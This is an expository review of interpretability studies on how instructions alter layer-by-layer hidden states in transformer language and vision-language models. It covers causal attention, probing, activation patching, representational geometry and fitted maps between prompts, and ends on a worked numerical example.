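# How instructions change the layers of language and vision-language models

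## How an instruction can act inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a vision-language model is one that also accepts images. Nearly all current models of both kinds are transformers, networks that process their input in a stack of layers. A user can give a model the same photograph with an instruction to describe it, name its style or count the people in it. The model's parameters stay the same each time, but its internal activity differs. Researchers measure that difference layer by layer and test which parts of it change the answer.

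Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave vision-language models the same set of photographs with two questions, "Are there people?" and "How many people?". For a photograph of three people, the right answers are "yes" and "three", so the two computations must diverge somewhere between input and output. To find out where, researchers need access to the model's internal numbers. They therefore work mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, of up to a few tens of billions of parameters. The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

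### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then updates every token's list, and the updated list is called the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token of the answer.

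*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream. At each token position, this stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A difference between our two questions at layer 25 may therefore have entered at layer 5, so a plot of differences over depth does not by itself show where each one began.

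Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it may draw on, reads from their hidden states and writes the weighted mixture into the token's own stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network, then processes each token separately. With $x_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ on entering layer $\ell$, and without the normalisation steps, a layer computes

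$$m_i = x_i^{\ell} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, W^{h} x_j^{\ell}, \qquad x_i^{\ell+1} = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i).$$

Here $a_{ij}^{h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when it updates token $i$, and the matrix $W^{h}$ determines what the head copies. Tokens other than $i$ appear only in the double sum, so an instruction can affect the hidden state of a different token only through attention.

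Most of the studies take their measurements at the last input token before the model's answer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte choose this token because the model selects its continuation there. The token depends on the prompt format. Their prompt for OPT-2.7B, an older language model, ends in "Answer:", while their prompts for chat models end in the markers that open the model's turn. The last token is not part of the question in either case, so any information about "how many" in its hidden state got there through attention.

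### Base and post-trained models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, which produces a post-trained model. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) compares three successive versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (training on instructions with good responses), and one after direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse responses). Each version starts from the one before it, so a difference between consecutive versions points to the training stage that separates them.

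Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. OPT-2.7B is a base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct is post-trained, but they also differ in size, training data and developer. If "How many people?" produces different patterns in the two models, post-training is only one possible cause.

### How an image enters a language model

Most of the vision-language models in this literature have three parts, which *RI-Prune* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes features for them. A connector converts the features into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model then takes these vectors, called image tokens, in the same sequence as the tokens of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL, they enter the context in the same way as ordinary token embeddings (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

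The simplest connector is a projector, a small network that converts features locally. Qwen3-VL's projector is a two-layer MLP that merges each two-by-two block of features into one image token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A larger picture yields more tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,305 image tokens per picture for Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark, compared with about 65 for the question and the system prompt (the fixed text at the start of the input).

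*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned vectors, called queries, that collect information from the encoder's output through attention. It produces 32 vectors whatever the image resolution. With one of the encoders, 257 feature vectors of 1,024 numbers each shrink to 32 vectors of 768. A linear layer then converts these to the language model's width, and they go before the text. A projector's token corresponds to a small area of the photograph, although the encoder has already mixed in some of the surroundings, whereas each Q-Former output can draw on the whole picture. Experiments on single image tokens therefore cannot pick out the token "where the left-hand person is" in BLIP-2.

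Some newer models also make depth harder to interpret, because the layer at which visual information appears partly reflects where the designers inserted it. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two other variants. The original DeepStack adds features from higher-resolution crops at its later insertion points. The version in the Granite models adds features from other encoder depths and several compressions of the final features.

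### What causal attention permits

The inner sum in the layer equation runs only over $j \le i$. This restriction, called causal attention, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an instruction cannot change the representations of tokens that come before it.

Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on that token and its position. In each layer, attention updates the state of token $i$ using only the states of that token and earlier ones, and the MLP brings in no other token. The hidden state of token $i$ therefore depends only on tokens up to $i$ at every layer. If two inputs share their first $k$ tokens, the hidden states of those $k$ tokens are identical throughout the network, however much training the model has had.

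When the image comes before the question, the image tokens have exactly the same hidden states for "Are there people?" and "How many people?". The two inputs first differ at the first word of the question, and this can change hidden states only from that word onward. When the question comes first, every image token can attend to it, so the image tokens' states can change with the question. The last input token comes after both the image and the question, so its state can differ between the two questions in either order.

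Abhinandan and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared each image token with its counterpart in a run on the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91, and the difference from 1 was due entirely to the system prompt before the image. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. The question's effect was therefore modest on average but much larger for some patches. When the researchers put the question on both sides of the image, the image tokens matched those of the question-first run with a cosine of 1.000, as the derivation requires, because image tokens cannot attend to the copy that comes after them.

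An instruction can change the image tokens without improving the model's answers. NaturalBench groups visual questions and counts a group only if every answer in it is right. On this benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with the question last. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the loss to the distance between question and answer. Attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with the question last. Four of their five models show the gap. The exception, Gemma-3-27B, is both their largest model and the only one whose image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so they cannot tell which of these properties removes the gap.

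The same constraint applies to text. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.54% with the passage after them. When the passage comes last, the answer token can still attend to everything, but the hidden states of the options contain no information from the passage. In encoder-only models, where attention runs in both directions, the gap was 0.02 points.

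Prompt order therefore limits what a study can find. Bigoulaeva and colleagues place the instruction before the query and look for a compact representation of the instruction at its last token. That representation cannot depend on the query, because the query comes later. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's format for OPT-2.7B likewise puts the question before the text, so the representations of the text tokens may change with the question. For images, they leave the format to each model's processor. BLIP-2 places its visual vectors before the text, and *RI-Prune* gives the usual order as system prompt, images, question. The same change at the last input token can thus arise in different ways, because attention may collect content that the instruction has already altered, or collect unaltered content differently. If a study puts the image first and finds that the instruction leaves the image tokens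 unchanged, that result follows from the causal mask.

The derivation covers only the causal language model, but an instruction can also change the visual features that model receives. In BLIP-2, the Q-Former extracts these features without using the instruction. *InstructBLIP* (2023) feeds the instruction's tokens into the Q-Former as well as the language model, where they interact with the queries. The visual vectors that enter the language model can therefore differ between our two questions, wherever the question appears in the prompt.

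### Probes, patching and knockouts

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states and then tested on new examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected 200 rephrasings of each of several instructions and trained a linear probe to tell from the hidden state which task an instruction described. The probe was right more than 98% of the time, in both base and post-trained models. A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover the number of people from the last input token when the instruction is "Are there people?", although a yes-or-no answer doesn't require a count.

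Activation patching tests use. Researchers replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run, let the remaining layers proceed and observe the output. If the model receives "Are there people?" but answers "three" after a patch from the "How many people?" run, the patched state carried enough to redirect the answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, express the effect as a restoration score,

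$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{original}}},$$

where every $p$ is the probability of the same answer, the one that belongs to the run supplying the patch (here "three"): $p_{\text{patched}}$ after the patch, $p_{\text{original}}$ in the receiving run without it, and $p_{\text{source}}$ in the supplying run. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it made the other answer as probable as in its own run. A low score needs care. After a patch at the last token, later layers can still attend to the words of the original question, and these may pull the answer back.

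Attention knockout tests whether a model needs a given attention connection. Researchers add minus infinity to chosen attention scores before the model turns them into weights. This sets those weights to zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. Abhinandan and colleagues cut the answer position's attention to the question at all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy fell by 0.056 when the question came last and did not fall when it came first. With the question first, cutting attention to the image lowered accuracy by 0.096. These losses understate the question's total influence, since its content can still reach the answer through other tokens. Salazar and colleagues object more generally that a model may switch to a substitute path once the usual one is gone. A knockout can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if the model normally uses the connection it removes.

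### Four meanings of "routing"

Researchers use "routing" to mean several different things. Cheng and Kriegeskorte define a model's routing strategy as a profile across layers. They fit five increasingly flexible classes of map from the hidden states under one question to those under another, and record how much of the change each class explains at each layer. They use only the hidden states at the last input token, so the profile doesn't show which tokens the information came from.

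Salazar and colleagues use "routing" to mean a path between token positions. For example, information about the people in the photograph may go straight from the image tokens to the last token, or through the tokens of the question. Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction representations as "circuit selectors", where a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. In most of the tasks they compare, nearly the same attention heads are active in the earliest layers, but the active heads differ more in later layers. Routing in this sense concerns which components carry out the later computation, and two instructions could differ in it even if the visual information takes the same path between positions.

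In mixture-of-experts models, "routing" has an older, literal meaning. A layer in these models contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a built-in router sends each token to a few of them. The largest Qwen3-VL model, for example, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion per token. None of the models in the three studies above has experts. "Routing" works well enough as a general term for how an instruction's effect spreads over layers, token positions and kinds of transformation, as long as expert selection has a separate name.

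## Comparing hidden states under different instructions

The most direct way to study an instruction's effect is to run a model on the same texts or images twice, once with instruction A and once with instruction B, and compare the hidden states. The two instructions are called a prompt pair, and the texts or images are called stimuli. The comparison shows how the states differ, but like a probe, it doesn't show which differences the model uses.

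### Measuring the difference

At one layer and one token position, the hidden states of all the stimuli make up a table of numbers with one row per stimulus. Call the tables for the two instructions $X^A$ and $X^B$. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measure the size of the change as a normalised squared distance,

$$\frac{\lVert X^B - X^A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^A\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table. A value of 0 means that the states are identical, and a value of 1 means that the difference is as large as the prompt-A states themselves. For two states of equal length, a value of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees between them, 0.1 to about 18 degrees and 1 to 60 degrees.

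This distance measures how much the states change but not how they change. To study that, researchers use representational geometry, the pattern of distances between the hidden states of different stimuli. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table of these pairwise distances under one instruction. Researchers compare it with a target RDM, which contains the distances that would result if only the instructed attribute mattered. For emotion, the target distance between two stories might be 0 if they have the same emotion and 1 if the emotions differ. For the number of people in a photograph, Cheng and Kriegeskorte use the difference between the counts. The Spearman correlation between the two RDMs depends only on the order of the distances. It is 1 if both RDMs rank the pairs identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

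The silhouette score measures how well the stimuli cluster by label. For stimulus $i$, it is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the mean distance to the other stimuli with the same label and $b_i$ is the mean distance to the stimuli of the nearest other label. The score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and is negative when a stimulus lies closer to another label's stimuli than to its own.

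Suppose there are four stories: a joyful and a sad one about a career, and a joyful and a sad one about travel. Each hidden state has two coordinates. Under a prompt that asks for the topic, a difference in emotion moves a story by 1 and a difference in topic moves it by 4. Under a prompt that asks for the emotion, these numbers swap. The six pairs of stories then have these distances:

| Pair of stories | Topic prompt | Emotion prompt | Emotion target |
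|---|---|---|---|
| Same emotion, different topic (2 pairs) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Same topic, different emotion (2 pairs) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 4.12 | 4.12 | 1 |

Under the topic prompt, one group of different-emotion pairs is closer together than the same-emotion pairs and the other is farther apart, so the correlation with the emotion target is 0. Under the emotion prompt, the same-emotion pairs are the closest, and the correlation rises to 0.87. It is below 1 because the target assigns the same distance to all four different-emotion pairs, while their actual distances are 4 and 4.12.

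With emotion labels, every story has the same silhouette score by symmetry. Under the topic prompt, $a$ is 4 and $b$ is the average of 1 and 4.12, or 2.56, so the score is about −0.36. Under the emotion prompt, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 4.06, so the score is about 0.75. The silhouette score and the correlation don't always change together. If the emotion prompt left a topic difference of 3 instead of 1, the silhouette score would drop to 0.33, but the correlation would stay at 0.87 because the order of the distances would be the same.

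The hidden states can still contain the information when the score is low. A straight line separates joyful stories from sad ones under both prompts, so a linear probe could tell them apart perfectly even where the correlation is 0. Under the topic prompt, topic accounts for most of the distance between stories.

An instruction can also shift the hidden states without changing their geometry. If instruction B moved every state by the same amount in the same direction, the normalised distance would rise but the RDM would stay the same. The normalised distance also depends on values the states share across the two runs. With the four stories centred on zero, switching from the topic prompt to the emotion prompt gives a normalised distance of 1.06. If every state also had a third coordinate of 10 under both prompts, the same reorganisation would give 0.04.

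### Six models and six datasets

Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied these measures to three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). The models have 28 to 36 layers, so the researchers plotted results against normalised depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers). The language models received the first three datasets below, and the vision-language models received the other three.

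| Dataset | Stimuli | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionalStory | 1,920 short stories | 8 emotions, 8 topics |
| WritingStyle | 1,440 short passages | 6 styles, 4 topics |
| Number | 1,247 texts | the numbers mentioned, the kind of numerical task |
| EmoSet | 1,600 images | 8 emotions, 4 kinds of content |
| StyleTransfer | 1,920 images | 7 styles, 4 scenes |
| COCO | 1,000 photographs | whether people are present, how many |

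Each dataset has two attributes, so the researchers can sort the same examples in two ways, such as stories by topic or by emotion. They also tried to remove shortcuts. Without controls, the language model that generated the stories tended to use the name Maya in joyful stories and Marcus in angry ones, so the stories' hidden states might have clustered by name. The researchers therefore assigned names from a balanced pool of 100 and rotated through 120 scenarios. For WritingStyle, they had the same neutral content written in all six styles. COCO is harder to balance because the number of people in a photograph determines whether there are any. States that only separate photographs with people from those without will therefore partly match the target for counting.

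The prompts come in three forms: open questions, yes-or-no questions about a single value, and irrelevant factual questions. These prompts form six groups of pairs.

| Relation between the prompts | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Different attributes, both open | What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Different attributes, both yes-or-no | Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? |
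| Same attribute, open then yes-or-no | What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? |
| Same attribute, both yes-or-no | Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? |
| Irrelevant, then open | What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Irrelevant, then yes-or-no | What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? |

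For open questions about different attributes, the normalised squared distance at the last input token was about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ in the early layers and $10^{-1}$ to 1 at the top. It grew almost continuously with depth, and the curve had a similar shape across models and for both text and images. The distance grew in the same way for the other five groups.

The hidden states changed most in the two groups with an irrelevant prompt A and least in pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same attribute. The other three groups fell in between. Switching from "What emotion does this text express?" to "Does this text express joy?" thus changed the states more than switching from a yes-or-no question about joy to one about sadness, although all of these questions concern emotion. Yes-or-no questions about different attributes also produced a larger change than those about the same attribute,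 so the distance evidently reflects both the form of the expected answer and the attribute. The answer to the irrelevant prompts is "Paris" whatever the story says, and much of the large distance in those groups may arise because the model needs the story for only one of the two answers.

### Why a growing distance does not locate the computation

It would be natural to conclude from these curves that the instruction does most of its work in the top layers. But differences persist in the residual stream, so the difference at the top is a running total. Let $d^{\ell}$ be the difference between a token's states under the two prompts on entering layer $\ell$, and let $u_A^{\ell}$ and $u_B^{\ell}$ be what that layer adds in each run. After $L$ layers, the difference is

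$$d^{L} = d^{0} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(u_B^{\ell} - u_A^{\ell}\right).$$

If each of 30 layers added a difference of the same size, in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the squared distance between the hidden states would grow steadily. After the last layer it would be 30 times as large as after the first, even though every layer contributed equally.

In the chat formats and the OPT-2.7B format, the last input token is not part of the question. Its states are therefore equal before the first layer, apart from any information about position, and $d^0$ is close to zero. The difference between the states is bound to grow somewhat once attention brings in anything from the instruction.

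Later layers can also enlarge a difference from earlier layers without doing anything specific to the instruction. Suppose the two states differ along one direction, and every layer strengthens the component along that direction by 10% in both runs. After 30 layers the difference is about 17 times as large, and its square about 300 times. If the rest of the state stayed constant, the normalised squared distance would grow from 0.001 to about 0.3, roughly the range in the measured curves.

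Finally, the last token receives information that other tokens have already processed. The hidden states of the instruction's tokens might encode the task by layer 5, and an attention head might copy that information to the last token at layer 20. Measurements at the last token would then show a change at layer 20. To find the layer where the instruction takes effect, researchers have to intervene, for example by swapping the hidden states of the instruction's tokens between runs, one layer at a time.

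### Alignment with the instructed task

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also asked whether the states reorganise around the attribute named in the instruction. They computed the RDM correlation and the silhouette score under each prompt, using prompt B's labels for both. Averaged over models and datasets, alignment rose with depth, and in the top layers the prompt-B states were clearly better aligned than the prompt-A states. They illustrated this with the COCO photographs at layer 27 of the 28-layer LLaVA-OneVision. Under "How many people are in this image?", photographs with similar counts lie close together, and the distance grows with the difference in count. The states lack this gradation under "Are there people in this image?".

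Any model that follows the instruction should show some of this late alignment. If the model is about to write "joy" for some stories and "sadness" for others, its hidden states for the two groups have to differ by then. The alignment could come from preparing the answer alone, and measurements at the last token can't show whether the model also represents the stories differently under the two prompts.

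### Does the instruction change how the model represents the text?

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured the average hidden state over a sentence's tokens and, separately, the hidden state of the last token in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their main dataset has 500 test sentences, each labelled for sentiment, topic and intent. The instruction comes before the sentence, so causal attention allows it to change the hidden states of the sentence's tokens. As a baseline, they used the same format without the instruction.

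Their measure is manifold capacity. The states of all sentences in one category form a cloud, and the measure captures how easily flat boundaries separate the clouds. The researchers project the states at random into fewer dimensions and find the number of dimensions, $D^*$, at which a flat boundary becomes likely to separate one category from the rest. Capacity is $P/D^*$, where $P$ is the number of categories, so it is higher when the categories stay separable in fewer dimensions. With five categories, a $D^*$ of 50 gives a capacity of 0.1 and a $D^*$ of 25 gives 0.2.

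The instruction raised capacity at the last token well above the baseline, an effect that appeared as early as layer 8 of 32 and lasted through the final layer. It made little difference in the sentence's own tokens. Worked examples in the prompt (demonstrations) changed those tokens considerably in the early and middle layers. Demonstrations of a different task on the same kind of sentence also helped, though less. The model therefore seems to extract much the same features from a sentence with or without an instruction, and the instruction mainly affects which features reach the last token and how they are arranged.

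Layer 8 is much earlier than the top layers where Cheng and Kriegeskorte find clear alignment. The two results are compatible because capacity depends on whether some boundary can separate the categories, while the RDM correlation depends on whether the attribute dominates the distances. In the four-story example, emotion is separable under the topic prompt even though the RDM correlation is 0. An attribute could therefore become easier to separate in early layers but dominate the distances only near the output. The baselines also differ, since Kirsanov and colleagues compare an instruction with no instruction, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte compare two instructions.

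Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested more directly whether a relevant instruction improves the representation of a text. They expected, for instance, that a toxicity probe would do better on comments that follow "Is this a toxic comment?" than on comments that follow a question about sentiment. They trained probes on hidden states from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using eight datasets and 26 templates: five for each of four tasks, five lists of random words, and the unmodified text.

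The relevance of a prompt had no consistent effect. On the toxicity and film-review datasets, nearly any added text, even random words, improved BERT's representations, while every prompt made GPT-2's worse. In topic classification, even the relevant prompts did not significantly improve BERT's representations. Prompts mostly made no significant difference in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main exception was one dataset where most prompts lowered the score for BERT's last layer but the relevant prompt did not.

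One of their controls separates the presence of an instruction from its effect inside the model. They averaged the hidden states of the template and the comment separately, then took the mean of the two averages. This moves all comments by the same amount, like the uniform shift described earlier. With this control, probe scores for BERT's last layer on the toxicity dataset varied only between 60.47 and 60.49 across the prompts. Any larger effect must come from attention between the instruction and the text.

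These results fit the small change that Kirsanov and colleagues found in the sentence tokens. In their main comparisons, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy averaged over all tokens in the last or second-to-last layer, which would mostly hide an effect concentrated at one token. They also used small, older models that were not trained to follow instructions, and they caution that larger instruction-tuned models may behave differently. Their findings are evidence against the assumption that a relevant prompt always improves a text's representation, but they are weak evidence about how instructions affect the last token in a current chat model.

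### Well-organised states and wrong answers

Better separation does not guarantee a better answer. Kirsanov and colleagues compared runs that used different sets of five demonstrations. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, while capacity at the last token in the final layer hardly changed. The worst and best runs also had nearly the same capacity profile across the layers. Even the least accurate runs had higher capacity than the run with a plain instruction, although the plain-instruction run answered better on average than runs with five or fewer demonstrations.

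The researchers attribute these failures to the readout, the model's final step from hidden state to word scores. A newly trained classifier could separate the categories, but the model's own readout doesn't use the directions that separate them. The same explanation fits an experiment in which they swapped the labels consistently, so that joyful sentences were labeled "Anger". Capacity stayed about as high as with the correct labels, but accuracy was low whether answers were scored against the correct labels or the swapped ones. An answer counted only if the first token of the right label had the highest score in the whole vocabulary, so some of the failures may be cases in which the model continued with something other than a category name.

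Straightening, another geometric measure, also does not track success across tasks. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the base version of Gemma-2-27B. At any layer, the states of successive tokens form a path, and the researchers measured the average angle between one step and the next. They define straightening as the decrease in this angle from the first layer to a later one. They tested the hypothesis that a straighter path makes the next token easier to predict, because the model can extend the line.

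In one task, the results fit the hypothesis well. The researchers assigned 36 common words to the points of a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks over the grid as lists of words. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on the hidden grid. Straightening in layers 15 to 25 also increased, and its correlation with the neighbours' scores was 0.99, though over only five context lengths.

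In question-and-answer tasks, the relationship did not hold. When the model received examples of countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer did not change significantly. In a set of riddles, the answer's path became less straight as examples accumulated. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. Their capital-city analysis covers only examples that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether the paths of right and wrong answers differ. They also made no interventions, so their results don't establish whether straightening helps prediction, even on the grid.

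### Compression in the middle layers

The alignment curves rise towards the output, but another way of grouping the states gives a minimum or maximum in the middle of the network. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, gave models ten simple tasks through examples, such as mapping a letter to the next one or picking the first item of a list. They ran each task 100 times, normally with 15 examples per prompt. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, they computed

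$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average last-token state for task $t$ and $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the mean squared distance of its runs from that average. They then summed over all pairs of tasks. The result is small when runs of the same task lie close together and different tasks lie far apart.

This ratio fell through the early layers, reached a minimum in the middle and rose again. The pattern appeared in several transformer families and also in Mamba, which doesn't use attention. A randomly initialised model had a flat curve, and the U-shape developed during training. The researchers also applied the final readout to the intermediate states to see whether the answer was already available. Accuracy stayed low until about the layer where the ratio was lowest, then climbed. They infer that the early layers compress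 the examples into a compact representation of the task, which the later layers apply to the query.

This is compatible with alignment that keeps rising to the top layer, because Jiang and colleagues group the states by task, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte group them by the correct answer within one task. If the difference between joy and sadness in the four stories under the emotion prompt grows from 4 to 8 as the model prepares its answer, the silhouette score for emotion improves from 0.75 to 0.88. The variance within the emotion task also rises, from 4.25 to 16.25, which makes the task's runs look less compact. The same layers can therefore separate the answers more clearly while grouping the runs less tightly by task. However, Jiang and colleagues used examples rather than instructions. The two affect sentence tokens differently in Llama-3.1-8B, so the position of the minimum may not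 carry over to instructions.

### Contexts that the model has to infer

An instruction names the task, but a model can also work out from feedback which rule applies. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave models and people a task with four nonsense words, each of which called for the response "left" or "right". At unannounced moments, all the correct responses reversed. After one error, someone who knows that the responses reverse together can infer the new response to every word, while someone who has memorised them separately has to relearn each one. In sessions where open-weight models made this inference, accuracy fell to near 0% at the reversal and recovered to about 80% on the next trial. Such sessions were less common among models than among people, and more common in larger models.

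The researchers examined the hidden states just before the response in the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families. They tested whether a classifier trained to identify the current rule under some conditions also worked under others, and whether the direction from one rule to the other stayed parallel across conditions. In the four-story example, emotion would pass both tests under either prompt because the direction from joy to sadness is the same for career and travel stories. These measures therefore detect an orderly arrangement even when the attribute contributes little to the overall distances.

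Lower layers encoded which nonsense word the model had seen. The arrangement by rule was concentrated in the middle-to-higher layers and accompanied successful inference, a closer link between geometry and behaviour than the few-shot studies found. When Zeng and Wang regularised the geometry of the higher layers towards this arrangement, generalisable inference became 2.7 times as common. This supports the idea that the arrangement contributes to inference, although the procedure may have altered other properties of the models. The models also inferred the rule from a long history of trials, and an explicit instruction may produce its effects at other depths.

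## Fitting a map from one instruction's hidden states to another's

Distances and clustering scores don't show what kind of change an instruction makes. The instruction might move every story's state by the same amount, rotate the whole cloud of states, or stretch it along emotion and shrink it along topic.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tell these possibilities apart by fitting maps that predict a stimulus's hidden state under prompt B from its state under prompt A. One map has to work for all the stimuli, so it can't store a separate correction for each one. The researchers fit five classes of map, called tiers, at each layer.

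### The five tiers

Let $x$ be the hidden state of one stimulus under prompt A, written as a row of numbers.

| Tier | Predicted prompt-B state | What the map can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | move all states by the same amount |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | $b + c\,(x-a)\,Q$ | also rotate or reflect the cloud of states, and resize it by one factor |
| Rigid with axis-wise scaling | $b + (x-a)\,Q\,S$ | also stretch or shrink each coordinate by its own factor |
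| Affine | $b + (x-a)\,M$ | also mix the coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | $b + g(x-a)$ | also bend the cloud |

Here $a$ and $b$ are vectors, and $c$ is a positive number. $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. $S$ is a diagonal matrix, $M$ is any square matrix, and $g$ is a small neural network. In principle, each class contains the one above it. For example, if all the diagonal entries of $S$ equal $c$, axis-wise scaling becomes uniform scaling.

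Each tier's parameters are chosen to minimise $\lVert X^B - f(X^A)\rVert_F^2$, the total squared error between predicted and actual prompt-B states. The best translation is the difference between the two mean states, $b = \mu^B - \mu^A$. For the other tiers, $a = \mu^A$ and $b = \mu^B$, and the rest of the map is fitted to the centred tables $\tilde X^A$ and $\tilde X^B$, which have their means subtracted.

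The rigid map comes from a method called orthogonal Procrustes. It starts from the cross-covariance $C = \tilde X^{A\top}\tilde X^B$, whose entries show which prompt-A coordinates vary together with which prompt-B coordinates across the stimuli. A singular value decomposition, $C = U\Sigma V^\top$, finds pairs of directions, one under each prompt, and orders them by how strongly the stimuli vary together along them. The best rotation turns each prompt-A direction onto its prompt-B partner:

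$$Q = UV^\top, \qquad c = \frac{\langle \tilde X^A Q,\, \tilde X^B\rangle}{\lVert \tilde X^A\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

For axis-wise scaling, the researchers keep this $Q$ and compute the rotated states $Z = \tilde X^A Q$. Ordinary least squares then gives a factor for each coordinate, $s_j = \langle Z_j, \tilde X^B_j\rangle / \lVert Z_j\rVert^2$. Because they don't refit $Q$ at this step, the result can fit less well than the best map in the class.

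The affine map comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$M = (\tilde X^{A\top}\tilde X^A + \lambda I)^{-1}\tilde X^{A\top}\tilde X^B, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The penalty gives a unique solution even when there are fewer stimuli than coordinates. The nonlinear tier uses a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained for 200 passes over the training stimuli.

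A more flexible map can match its training data more closely without predicting new stimuli any better. The researchers therefore use five-fold cross-validation: they split the stimuli into five parts, fit each map on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. Let $\mathrm{RSS}_k$ be the squared error that tier $k$ leaves on the held-out stimuli, and $\mathrm{RSS}_0 = \lVert X^B - X^A\rVert_F^2$ the error from predicting no change at all. The explained share and the increment for each tier are

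$$R_k^2 = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}_0 - \mathrm{RSS}_k}{\mathrm{RSS}_0}, \qquad \Delta R_k^2 = R_k^2 - R_{k-1}^2.$$

This $R^2$ compares a prediction with the unchanged prompt-A state instead of the usual mean, so it measures the share of the change caused by the prompt that the map explains. The five increments and the unexplained remainder add up to 1. An increment is negative if the more flexible map predicts held-out stimuli less well than the simpler one. The tier profile is the plot of these increments across layers.

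### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, and four stimuli have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) under prompt A. Prompt B changes each state $(x, y)$ to $(3 + 2x,\ 0.5y)$, so the four states become (5, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). For simplicity, we fit and test the maps on the same four points.

Predicting no change gives squared errors of 16, 4, 9.25 and 9.25, or 38.5 in total. The mean moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0), so the best translation adds 3 to the first coordinate, which lowers the total squared error to 2.5.

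The cross-covariance is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so $Q$ is the identity and the rigid map doesn't rotate anything. Its scale is $(4+1)/4 = 1.25$, which lies between the true factors of 2 and 0.5, and the error barely falls. Axis-wise scaling recovers both factors exactly.

| Map | Remaining squared error | Share of the change added |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38.5 | |
| Translation | 2.5 | 93.5% |
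| Rigid with uniform scaling | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| Rigid with axis-wise scaling | 0 | 5.8% |

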